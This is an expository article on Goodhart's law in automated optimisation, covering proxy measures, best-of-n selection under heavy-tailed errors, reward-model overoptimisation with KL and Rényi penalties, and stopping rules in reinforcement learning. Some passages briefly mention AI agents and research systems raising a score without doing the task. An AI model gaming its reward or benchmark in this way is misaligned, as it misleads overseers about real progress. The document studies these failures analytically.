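# Stall points in automated optimisation: when a proxy measure stops capturing the real goal

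## What it means for optimisation to stall on a proxy

In automated optimisation, a program changes something, such as a language model, a piece of code or an experimental design, scores the result, and keeps what scores better. The score is usually a proxy for a goal that no program can score directly. Up to some point, a higher score also means progress towards the goal, but after that the score may keep rising while progress stalls or reverses.

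Teaching to the test is a familiar example from schools. Fourth-grade reading scores on Kentucky's state examination, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System, rose sharply from 1992 to 1994, as Education Week (2008) reported. Over the same period, the state's fourth-grade reading scores fell slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carried no rewards or penalties for schools. Daniel Koretz, who studies educational testing, said the two sets of scores should have moved more or less together. He said parents care "whether their kids can read", and that by this measure the state gains were "bogus".

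The *true objective* is what the people running the optimisation want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here, they wanted children who can read. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that people optimise in its place, which was the state test score. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard they push to improve the proxy. In a school, that might be the hours spent practising the kinds of question on the state test; for a program, it is the number of candidates it tries, the number of training steps, or how far a model has moved from its starting point. NAEP served as a *held-out evaluation*, a test that the optimiser never sees and whose result never counts towards its score, so the result can be used to estimate the true objective.

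The comparison with NAEP gives only an estimate. NAEP is also a test, and two reading tests may cover somewhat different skills, so a gap between their results does not prove that the teaching failed to improve reading. The comparison is still useful because Kentucky's schools had far less reason to push up their NAEP scores.

### Four shapes of the curve

If the proxy and the true objective are plotted against optimisation pressure, both normally rise at first, though not always at the same rate. This happened in Texas in the 1990s, when the state reported extraordinary gains on its own high-stakes test. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared those gains with results on NAEP, a federal test. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas pupils improved significantly more on NAEP than pupils nationally, but less than they did on the state test. The state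 scores therefore overstated their progress, but they did make progress, and more of the same effort might well have produced more.

With further optimisation, the proxy may keep rising while the true objective levels off. The *stall point* is the amount of optimisation beyond which a higher proxy brings no measurable gain in the true objective. Kentucky's reading scores fit this pattern best. Their slight drop on NAEP could have been the start of a real decline, but we can't tell from two scores taken two years apart.

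The third shape is worse because the true objective falls as the proxy rises. The *turning point* is the amount of optimisation beyond which this happens. The philosopher Sven Neth gives a small example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The world has two good features, happiness x and beauty y, and its true value is x + y. Limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, so each further unit of either feature uses twice as much as the unit before. Neither feature can drop below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so the optimiser maximises x alone.

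The optimiser starts with happiness (x) and beauty (y) both at 3, so the true value (x + y) is 6, and it has spare resources. At first it can raise x, the proxy, without lowering y, and the true value climbs to about 6.58. Once the spare resources run out, raising x further reduces y by increasing amounts. When x reaches 4, y has dropped to 2 and the true value is back to 6. The proxy keeps rising until x is about 4.25 and y is zero, which leaves the true value at about 4.25, well below where it started.

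The result depends on the starting point, though. If the same procedure starts at x = 2 and y = 2, with a total of 4, it finishes at the same corner, which is now a small improvement. Neth uses this to show that maximising a proxy need not leave anyone worse off than before. But the total was 6 along the way, when x had reached 4 and y was still 2. Someone who compared only the start and the end would see a small improvement and miss that stopping earlier would have been much better.

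In the last shape, both lines are flat. This is a *search plateau*, where the proxy has also stopped rising because the optimiser finds nothing better. The proxy may be sound, and the search needs better candidates, a wider range of them, or a score fine enough to show which of two near-misses is closer. After a stall point, a stronger search only produces more proxy gains that don't serve the real goal, and after a turning point it makes the real outcome worse. The remedy in both cases is to find a better measure or stop. A stall and a search plateau look the same on the held-out line, so one needs to watch both lines.

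### Where the idea comes from

This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and it originated in monetary policy. In 1971 Britain's monetary authorities changed how they managed the money supply, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks elsewhere were having similar trouble. To control inflation, they chose a measure of the amount of money in the economy as an intermediate target that they hoped to manage. Each country picked the measure that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation.

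By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart’s law*, grants that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart remarked at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

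Goodhart later described a mechanism. People whose behaviour the authorities try to control have a reason to change it to meet the target. The authorities also want to show that they have hit their targets, so they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others. Chance may also have contributed. If a bank picks whichever of several measures has the best record, part of that record is probably due to luck and won't last.

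The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his claim that the more an indicator is used in social decisions, the more it is exposed to "corruption pressures" and the more apt it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's remark lacks the second point, that the activity being measured may suffer as well as the measure. If a school spends its reading lessons on test drill, its scores become less trustworthy and its pupils get fewer reading lessons.

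The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her article, *‘Improving ratings’*, is about the spread of audit in British universities.

Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern did not claim that every proxy must fail. Goodhart described a tendency, and Campbell described a matter of degree. Strathern's sentence is the most sweeping, but it concerns only how good the measure is, and what it measures may still improve. In Texas, pupils were still making gains after the state test had become a poor gauge of how large those gains were.

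Maximising a proxy can be harmless even when the proxy leaves out something people care about. In Neth's second example, the true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y alone, and x + y may not exceed 5. Maximising the proxy pushes x as low as it can go, which is the right result because a unit of y counts the same towards the limit as a unit of x but adds twice as much true value. If neither feature can fall below zero, the optimiser ends at x = 0 and y = 5, with a true value of 10, the highest available.

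### Four variants

Whether a proxy remains useful depends on how it diverges from the goal, and "Goodhart's law" covers several different ways this can happen. Manheim and Garrabrant use the phrase for optimisation pushed so far that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", which includes both the stall point and the turning point. They sort the causes into four variants.

In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Pupils with the best marks in one exam will on average do slightly worse in the next, because some of them were lucky the first time. The two researchers treat this as the most basic of the four variants, since every inexact measure has it.

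The *extremal* variant arises when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge's readings are a fair guide to storm damage up to the highest wind speed it was designed for. In stronger winds the gauge may read too low, so a given reading can go with more damage than it did before.

In the *causal* variant, intervening changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. For example, someone might use a model of wind speeds to choose a site, then build so many windmills there that they alter the wind and make the model inaccurate. This can happen even if the person understood the original relationship perfectly. In a cruder case, a teacher changes students' marks, which raises the measure without affecting learning.

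The *adversarial* variant needs a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it, and India ended up with more snakes than before.

The variants often occur together, and the same act can count as a different variant depending on the role of the person who does it. When a teacher changes marks, it is a causal case if the teacher set up the scheme and an adversarial case if the scheme exists to judge the teacher.

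*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the 2017 post in which Garrabrant first set out the four variants, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is mostly fair as history, since Goodhart's explanation involves people reacting to a target. But the broader classification is more useful for automated optimisation, because a program that draws candidates at random and keeps the top scorer can stall through luck alone, without anyone reacting to the target.

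### Why anyone uses a proxy

People optimise a proxy mostly because nobody can write down the goal itself or measure it in time. Neth lists some everyday substitutes: step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research. People can use these to make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure. A proxy may simplify the goal by leaving out some of what matters, as a step count leaves out sleep. It may include everything but with the wrong weights, because nobody knows the right ones. Or it may be a different quantity that people believe is correlated with the goal.

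The difficulty is greatest for research agents, AI systems that propose, run and evaluate their own experiments in a loop. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes such systems formally and treats the true quality of research as a function that no one can compute. The system instead optimises the score from its evaluator, which may be code, a language model acting as judge, or a human. Akhbari calls the difference between this score and the true quality the *proxy-quality gap*, and counts the evaluator as part of the system because any reported gain is only as reliable as the evaluator's match with true quality.

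The real goal can be impractical to measure directly, as in Akhbari's example of an AI system whose task is to build a more capable successor. The successor's true quality is how much better it is at building its own successor, which becomes visible only over a long horizon. An optimisation loop has to keep or reject each change well before then, so some existing systems rewrite their own supporting code and keep the edits that raise a benchmark score. A milder form of the same problem arises wherever a search makes thousands of attempts and an expert would need a day to judge each one, so these searches could not be automated without a proxy either.

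A stall can arise in several ways. The score may contain noise, so that harder selection increasingly favours candidates that scored well by chance. It may omit something that the optimiser can sacrifice for a higher score, or track the goal only within the range where people first checked it. A program that repeatedly scores itself on the same data can fit the random quirks of that data. A capable agent may find a way to raise the score without doing the task. Sometimes the score reaches its ceiling or rates every available candidate the same, leaving the search on a plateau.

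## Selecting on an imperfect measure brings shrinking returns

In the simplest model of the regressional variant, in which selection favours candidates that scored well by luck, each candidate has a true value V and a proxy score U = V + error. In *best-of-n*, the optimiser draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest U. How much of the winner's score comes from V depends on how often very large errors occur and whether the error is related to V.

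### Normal errors

Suppose V and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero. If their variances are equal, the two are interchangeable, so each has an expected value of U/2 given their sum U.

If the variances differ, a candidate that scores U has an expected true value of bU, where

b = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(error)).

The rule holds because its error, V − bU, is independent of U. With b set as above, the error and U have zero covariance, which implies independence for jointly normal quantities. The error therefore averages zero whatever the score. Best-of-n chooses by U alone, so the winner's expected V is b times its expected U.

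In the table below, both variances are 1, so b is 1/2. An average candidate has a score of zero and a true value of zero.

| Candidates drawn | Winner's expected score U | Winner's expected true value V | Expected V if a perfect measure picked the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The true value never falls as n grows, but the gains shrink. The first ten candidates add about 1.1, the next 90 add about 0.7, and the next 900 add about 0.5. Meanwhile, the gap between the score and the true value widens from 1.09 at 10 candidates to 2.29 at 1,000.

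Returns would shrink even with a perfect measure, because the highest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln n). *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses this standard result to analyse best-of-n. Measurement error then reduces the gain by a constant proportion. In this example, for any n, the winner is on average about 71% as good as the one a perfect measure would have picked.

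A noisier measure raises the expected score of the top-scoring candidate but lowers its expected true value. If the error has a variance of 4 instead of 1, the top-scoring candidate out of 1,000 has an expected score of about 7.25 and an expected true value of only about 1.45.

The search can still reach a stall point. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 candidates adds about 0.14 to the true value, and a held-out evaluation with a larger margin of error than that could easily miss the gain. But the search can't reach a turning point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also argued in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if independent noise of this kind were the only problem, the true value would have to rise whenever the proxy did. In their experiments the true value sometimes fell as the proxy rose, so either the noise was of another kind or there was another problem as well.

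### When large errors are common

If V is still normal with variance 1, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1, then an error above 10 turns up once in 1,000 candidates and one above 100 once in a million. (Every error is now at least 1, but adding the same amount to all scores doesn't change the ranking.) This error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

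When V and the error are both normal with variance 1, a candidate that scores 10 is about 72 billion times as likely to have an even split of 5 and 5 as a V of 0 and an error of 10, because two moderately large values from a normal distribution are far more probable together than one extremely large value. With the heavy-tailed error, a V of 0 and an error of 10 is instead about 17,000 times as likely as the even split.

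A very high score is therefore mostly due to error and is almost no evidence of a high V. As the search considers more candidates, the expected true value of its winner gets closer to that of a random pick. A candidate that scores 10, roughly the best score among 1,000 candidates, has an expected true value of about 0.4, compared with 5 if the errors were normal. One that scores 100, which takes about a million candidates to find, has an expected true value of about 0.04.

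Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. They considered an optimiser that accepts any candidate with U at or above a threshold t, and asked what happens to the expected V of the accepted candidates as t rises. It returns to the average of all candidates under these conditions:

- V and the error are independent, and V has a finite mean.
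- The error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. It means that when two independent errors add up to something very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. Precisely, for some p > 1, the ratio of P(V > t) to P(error > t) tends to zero even after multiplication by t^p.

They also proved a converse. Suppose V is independent of the error and has a finite mean but no upper limit. Suppose also that, as t grows, the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t, which is true of normal errors. Then the expected V of the accepted candidates grows without limit.

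The third condition matters in practice, because heavy-tailed errors do little damage if real successes are even more heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed the case where V and the error both follow power laws. If V has the heavier tail, the correlation between V and the score tends to 1 among the very top scorers. A venture fund might be in this position if its few huge winners dwarf its misjudgements.

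Exponential errors are the borderline case, in which stricter selection eventually stops raising the expected V at all. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the error is exponential. If the error averages 0.1, their formula gives the top tenth of candidates an expected V of about 0.90, and stricter selection leaves it there. If the error averages 1, the plateau is at 0.58, barely above the 0.5 of a random pick, and it begins once the optimiser discards the bottom 37%. The plateau occurs because the exponential distribution is memoryless. Once the threshold is above 1, every candidate needs a positive error to pass, and raising the threshold further cuts every candidate's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of good and bad candidates among those that pass stays the same.

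When the error followed a power law instead of an exponential distribution, the expected V first rose and then dropped sharply back towards 0.5. Heavy tails can produce a turning point even though the error is unrelated to V.

Such a turning point may lie far beyond any realistic search. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated best-of-n up to n = 512 with errors drawn from Student's t-distribution, whose tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom decrease. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true value peaked and then fell in every simulation. With 30, it was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall back to the average.

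### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers also apply optimisation pressure through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust a language model (the *policy*) so that its answers score well with a *reward model*, a second model that they have trained to predict human judgements. Since the reward model makes mistakes, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The training then maximises

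expected U − β × KL(new policy, starting policy),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* is the sum, over all possible outputs, of P log(P/Q), with P the output's probability under the new policy and Q its probability under the starting one. The hope is that the reward model stays accurate as long as the policy stays near its starting point.

This can fail when rewards have heavy tails. Suppose that under the starting policy, the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Outputs with a reward above 1,000 then have a combined probability of one in a billion. Raising that to 1% increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. The optimiser can get about the same increase with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 by giving outputs with a reward above a million a combined probability of one in 100,000. If the rewards were normal with variance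 1, raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 to 1% would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

Kwa and colleagues proved that for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, some policy reaches the target average reward within the permitted KL divergence, however high the target and however small the divergence. If V is light-tailed, a policy that stays so close to the starting policy can't gain much true value. They call the result *catastrophic Goodhart*, in which the proxy reward is arbitrarily high but the true value is no higher than the starting policy's. But when V and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty.

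The theorem proves that these bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues say that other kinds of policy also score highly, and that training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, and perhaps V too. They think the danger is greater when developers fix the KL divergence instead, as some do. Bounding the reward would prevent the problem but can introduce another. For example, a trading system with bounded rewards would get about the same reward for a huge loss as for an even larger one.

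In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a different penalty, the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability much more heavily. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 for the first shift and 18.4 for the second, so the penalty grows as the shift favours rarer and more extreme outputs. They proved that limiting this divergence also limits how far the average proxy reward can rise. The proof covers many heavy tails, though not power laws like the one in the example, and it doesn't guarantee that any of the rise is a real improvement.

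To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model. They artificially made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping their sign. They used a stronger reward model, which played no part in training, as a stand-in for the true objective. Scores from this stronger model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but under Rényi penalties they typically rose and levelled off, which is still a stall but an improvement on collapse.

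This manipulation would not have affected best-of-n. As Gui and colleagues point out, best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, and raising them to a power leaves that order unchanged. Training, by contrast, depends on average rewards, which a few enormous values can dominate. A heavy-tailed score is therefore not in itself a warning sign for best-of-n, which runs into trouble when the top of the ranking contains mostly errors.

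### When the error depends on the true value

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of V, but in practice it often isn't. A grader may accept a confident wrong answer more often than a hesitant one, and code that skips the work may run faster than code that does it.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption and defines four possible outcomes. Each describes what happens among candidates that score above a threshold as the threshold rises towards the highest possible score.

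| Outcome | Correlation between V and U among the selected | Expected V of the selected |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Positive at every threshold beyond some point | Tends to the highest value V can take |
| Benign | Tends to zero | Tends to the highest value V can take |
| Weak | No condition | Beyond some threshold, stays below a fixed level that is itself below V's highest value |
| Strong | No condition | Tends to the lowest value V can take |

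The weak case is broad. It includes a plateau and also a fall back to the average, so it covers both stall points and turning points, and anything that meets the strong definition meets the weak one too. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used the words differently: "weak" for a correlation near zero among the top scorers, and "strong" for a negative one.)

In the independent normal model with equal variances, raising the score threshold keeps improving the group that passes it. The very top scorers are far better as a group than the rest, but their scores are too similar to show much about which of them is better.

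Dependence doesn't change this if V and the error are jointly normal and V has the larger variance. Majka and El-Mhamdi showed that the expected V still rises in proportion to the threshold, with a slope of

(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(error) + 2c),

where c is the covariance of V and the error. The requirement that V have the larger variance does real work. Let V have a variance of 1, the error a variance of 4, and c be −1.5, so that better candidates tend to get worse errors. U then has a variance of 2, exactly as in the first table, and the best of 1,000 again has an expected score of about 4.58. But the slope is now −1/4, and the winner's expected true value is about −1.15 instead of 2.29. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell the two cases apart. At least this failure is easy to catch, because the relationship is a straight line: the proxy misleads from the very first choice,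 and checking a modest random sample would reveal it.

The harder cases look fine at first. Yano and colleagues consider questions with right and wrong answers, where a reward model gives right answers the higher average score but wrong answers the more variable ones. Both sets of scores are normal. With few candidates the higher average decides, and best-of-n improves. With many candidates the wider spread decides, and the top score increasingly belongs to a wrong answer, until accuracy tends to zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

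n = exp(d² / 2s²),

where d is the difference between the two averages and s the difference between the two standard deviations. If d is 1 and s is 0.5, that happens at about 7 candidates. If s is 0.25, it takes about 3,000. A small change in the reward model can therefore move the danger from the first handful of samples to a point that few users would reach.

Gui and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a continuous true value, V, that lies within fixed limits. If the errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on V, extreme selection favours the value of V with the most variable errors. If that value is below average, selection does worse than picking at random. In one of their simulations where selection failed, the proxy still ranked candidates with an accuracy of 0.828, so a measure that is quite good at ordinary comparisons can still be very poor at picking the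 best of many.

Dependence between the error and V can also reverse the rule that heavier tails are worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case, V is never negative, the error has a power-law tail, and the largest errors go to the candidates with the lowest V. The expected V of the selected candidates tends to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. Raising the threshold tenfold divides the expected V by 100 when the tail's shape parameter is 3, and by 10,000 when it is 5, which gives a lighter tail. For goals with no lower limit, El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already found that the expected V can fall without limit if the error's tail is heaviest where V is most negative, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V.

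### What real errors look like

Most direct evidence on tails comes from reward models, and it suggests that their scores have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings of text with each of two open reward models, and used one of the two to score 16,000 answers from a chat model. The scores looked close to normal, apart from one ambiguous result on random strings. They also searched for strings with misleadingly high rewards, and found some with higher scores. But the chat model was very unlikely to produce these strings, so making it produce the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised average reward by only about 0.02. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, which is why they had to create heavy tails artificially.

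But light-tailed errors alone don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true value fall. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on V, meaning that whatever earns an answer an undeserved score also tends to make it bad. They allow that the reward models in those experiments may instead have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open reward models. Dependence seems more likely, since independence is a special case that needs a reason.

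Gui and colleagues examined the top-ranked answers on tasks where correct answers are known. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, for 65 pairs in total, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 pairs, the top-scoring eighth of answers included at least as many correct ones as expected by chance. The other six pairs were all in code generation. One of those reward models improved results up to n = 2, then lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. Three others reduced accuracy from the second candidate onwards, the worst by about 17 points. So selection on a learned reward mostly worked at this scale, and its failures appeared early.

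Measures outside language modelling may have more extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that when an algorithm changes its own environment, feedback can create heavy-tailed errors. In a toy model, they simulated a recommendation system whose test measure underestimated how quickly users get hooked on what they have already watched. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, when the best available was 56,539. This happened even though the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true objective across 100,000 versions of the system, which would reassure most people.

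Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the tail of the proxy reward separately for each prompt, which is sensible if some prompts are riskier than others. But they rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and use "heavy tail" to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. A heavy tail in that sense doesn't imply the extreme errors that Kwa and colleagues worry about.

A sample of candidates cannot rule out a defect that appears only at scores higher than any in the sample. Gui and colleagues showed that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores changes the result of best-of-n by at most nδ times the range of V. If the defect affects one candidate in 100,000, it can shift the best of 100 by at most 0.1% of that range, and a test on a few thousand candidates would probably miss it. A search through 100,000 candidates has about a 63% chance of including an affected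 candidate, and would then select one.

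## How further optimisation turns against the goal

Optimising a proxy further can harm the goal even when luck doesn't affect the proxy's scores. This happens when resources run out and the sacrifice that gives the best score is different from the one people would choose.

Suppose a team has ten hours to spend on two features of a product, x hours on one and y on the other, with x, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 10. The true objective is V = 3x + 2y. The proxy, U = 2x + 3y, counts both features but swaps their weights.

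The optimiser starts at x = 0 and y = 0 and uses *steepest ascent*, always moving in the direction that raises U fastest. It adds 3 units of y for every 2 of x, and each such step raises U by 13 and V by 12. It reaches the limit on hours at (4, 6), where U is 26 and V is 24. This is the turning point, because from there the optimiser can raise U only by moving hours from x to y, and each hour it moves adds 1 to U and takes 1 from V. It ends at (0, 10), where U is 30 and V is 20.

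A different proxy, 4x + y, also has the wrong weights. Steepest ascent on it reaches the limit at (8, 2), where V is 28. It then moves hours from y to x, which also raises V, and ends at (10, 0), where V reaches its maximum of 30. Even a proxy that counts only x leads straight to (10, 0).

A proxy's overall correlation with the goal doesn't predict whether it will reverse. If every allowed combination of x and y is equally likely, the correlation with V is 0.79 for 2x + 3y and 0.76 for x alone. Yet optimising x alone gives the best result, while optimising 2x + 3y eventually loses a sixth of the gain in V. While there are hours to spare, both features can increase, so the proxy's different weighting does no harm. Once the hours are used up, optimising 2x + 3y trades x for y, which lowers V. This resembles the extremal variant, in which a relationship between proxy and goal fails outside the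 range where people checked it.

Stopping at (4, 6) would avoid the loss, but V would still be 6 short of its maximum. Reaching that maximum would require a different proxy.

### Policies as points and rewards as directions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same geometry applies to reinforcement learning. In the paper's setting, an agent moves among a finite number of states, chooses an action at each step, and receives a reward that depends on the state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

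For every state s and action a, one can add up how often a policy takes that action in that state, giving later steps less weight. The resulting list of numbers, η(s, a), is the policy's *occupancy measure*. The policy's expected total reward is

J = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. Each policy is therefore a point in space, and each reward function is a direction in which J rises fastest. The points for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a flat-sided solid whose corners are policies that never choose at random. The triangle of allowed hours in the example is a two-dimensional polytope.

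Training against a proxy roughly follows steepest ascent. The policy moves in the proxy's direction until it meets a face of the polytope, then slides along that face to the next one, and so on to a corner. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90° and the policy starts inside the polytope, the first stretch always raises the true reward. (Karwowski and colleagues measure this angle after removing any part of a reward's direction in which no policy can move. An angle of zero then means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.)

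The true reward can fall only after the path hits a face. Let θ be the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and φ the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face. Sliding along the face means moving at 90° − φ to the proxy, and so at no more than 90° − φ + θ to the true reward. The true reward falls only if its angle to the path exceeds 90°, which requires θ to be larger than φ. The three proxies for V = 3x + 2y fit this rule:

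| Proxy | θ | φ | V on reaching the limit | Final V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 3y | 22.6° | 11.3° | 24 | 20 |
| 4x + y | 19.7° | 31.0° | 28 | 30 |
| x | 33.7° | 45.0° | 30 | 30 |

When θ is larger than φ, a reversal is possible but not certain. If the true objective were y alone, the proxy 2x + 3y would be 33.7° away from it, three times φ. The true value would still rise from 6 to 10 along the limit, because both the proxy and the true objective favour y over x.

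Karwowski and colleagues also proved that the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases along a path of steepest ascent. As the path continues, it meets faces closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction, so φ shrinks and a smaller disagreement is enough to cause a reversal. They use this to explain why reversals become more likely as optimisation pressure increases.

To see how often reversals happen, they simulated small artificial worlds:

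- square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells;
- grids with a cliff along one edge, where an agent next to the cliff had a 50% chance of slipping;
- randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states;
- branching trees.

Each world had two randomly drawn reward functions. One served as the true reward, and blending it with the other in different proportions produced ten proxies. Policies were then trained on each proxy at increasing levels of optimisation pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

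That figure depends heavily on the choice of worlds and proxies, and it includes drops of any size, most of them small. The patterns are more informative. Proxies further from the true reward caused larger drops, and closer ones tended to reach their turning point later. Agents that cared mostly about immediate rewards had smaller drops. The number of states made no significant difference, so this result gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger worlds.

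### A rule for stopping in time

The same angles give a rule for when to stop. Suppose developers don't know the true reward but believe that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. A step that makes an angle ψ with the proxy can lower some reward in that range only if ψ + θ is more than 90°. The developers should therefore stop as soon as

(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × (length of the proxy's direction vector),

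where the distance is between the occupancy measures before and after the step.

In the two-variable example with the proxy 2x + 3y, the true θ is 22.6° and the right-hand side is 1.39. On the way to the limit, the proxy gains 3.61 per unit of distance, so the optimiser continues. Along the limit, the proxy would gain only 0.71 per unit, so it stops at (4, 6).

Karwowski and colleagues proved that no step the stopping rule allows can lower any true reward within the assumed angle of the proxy. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance keeps falling along the path, the stopping point also has the highest worst-case true reward on that path.

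The rule can be too cautious. With the proxy 4x + y, the gain along the limit is 2.12 per unit of distance. Developers who knew that θ was 19.7° would have a threshold of 1.39 and would continue to the best point, (10, 0). If they knew only that θ was at most 35°, the threshold would be 2.37, so they would stop at (8, 2) and lose 2 units of V, even though continuing would not have caused a reversal.

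In the simulations, the rule prevented every reversal, but average losses ranged from 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of world. Losses were greatest in the cliff worlds and smallest in the random ones, where the median loss was about 0.1%. The rule makes sense when a reversal would be much worse than a missed gain. If the true reward lies outside the assumed angle, though, the guarantee no longer holds. Estimating occupancy measures in large systems may also be resource-intensive, and the estimates may be noisy.

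### Measures that leave something out

The proxy 2x + 3y at least counted everything that mattered. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when a measure that omits something must eventually do harm. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- The world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each.
- The attributes compete for shared resources, so raising any one of them uses up some of a common limit.
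- The proxy never changes. It rises with every attribute it includes and omits at least one.
- The optimiser eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

If the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could reduce one further and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy measures. This isn't necessarily bad, since in Neth's example, where the true value is x + 2y, driving x to zero was right.

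To guarantee harm, the model needs a further condition. For every level of true value, the set of possible states that are at least that good must be bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, if each extra unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under this condition, the true value ends up at or below any chosen level, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

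They also proved a converse, that if the set is unbounded for some level of true value, an optimiser can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while the true value keeps returning to that level or higher. A proxy that ignored y did no harm in the two-variable example because that example has no diminishing returns. Moving an hour from y to x adds 1 to V, however many hours x already has.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the harmful case with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about four quantities, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

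Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, that diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and that nothing can fall below zero. Steepest ascent on the proxy then gives:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Resources run out | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Turning point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
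| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Here the true value continues to rise for a while after the resources run out. The first trades are worthwhile because the system has plenty of diversity and well-being but not much revenue or engagement. Later trades lose more value than they gain, and the true value finishes below where it started. The floor at zero limits the loss. The unlimited losses in the theorem can occur only if an omitted attribute can fall far below acceptable levels, as when a community becomes actively hostile.

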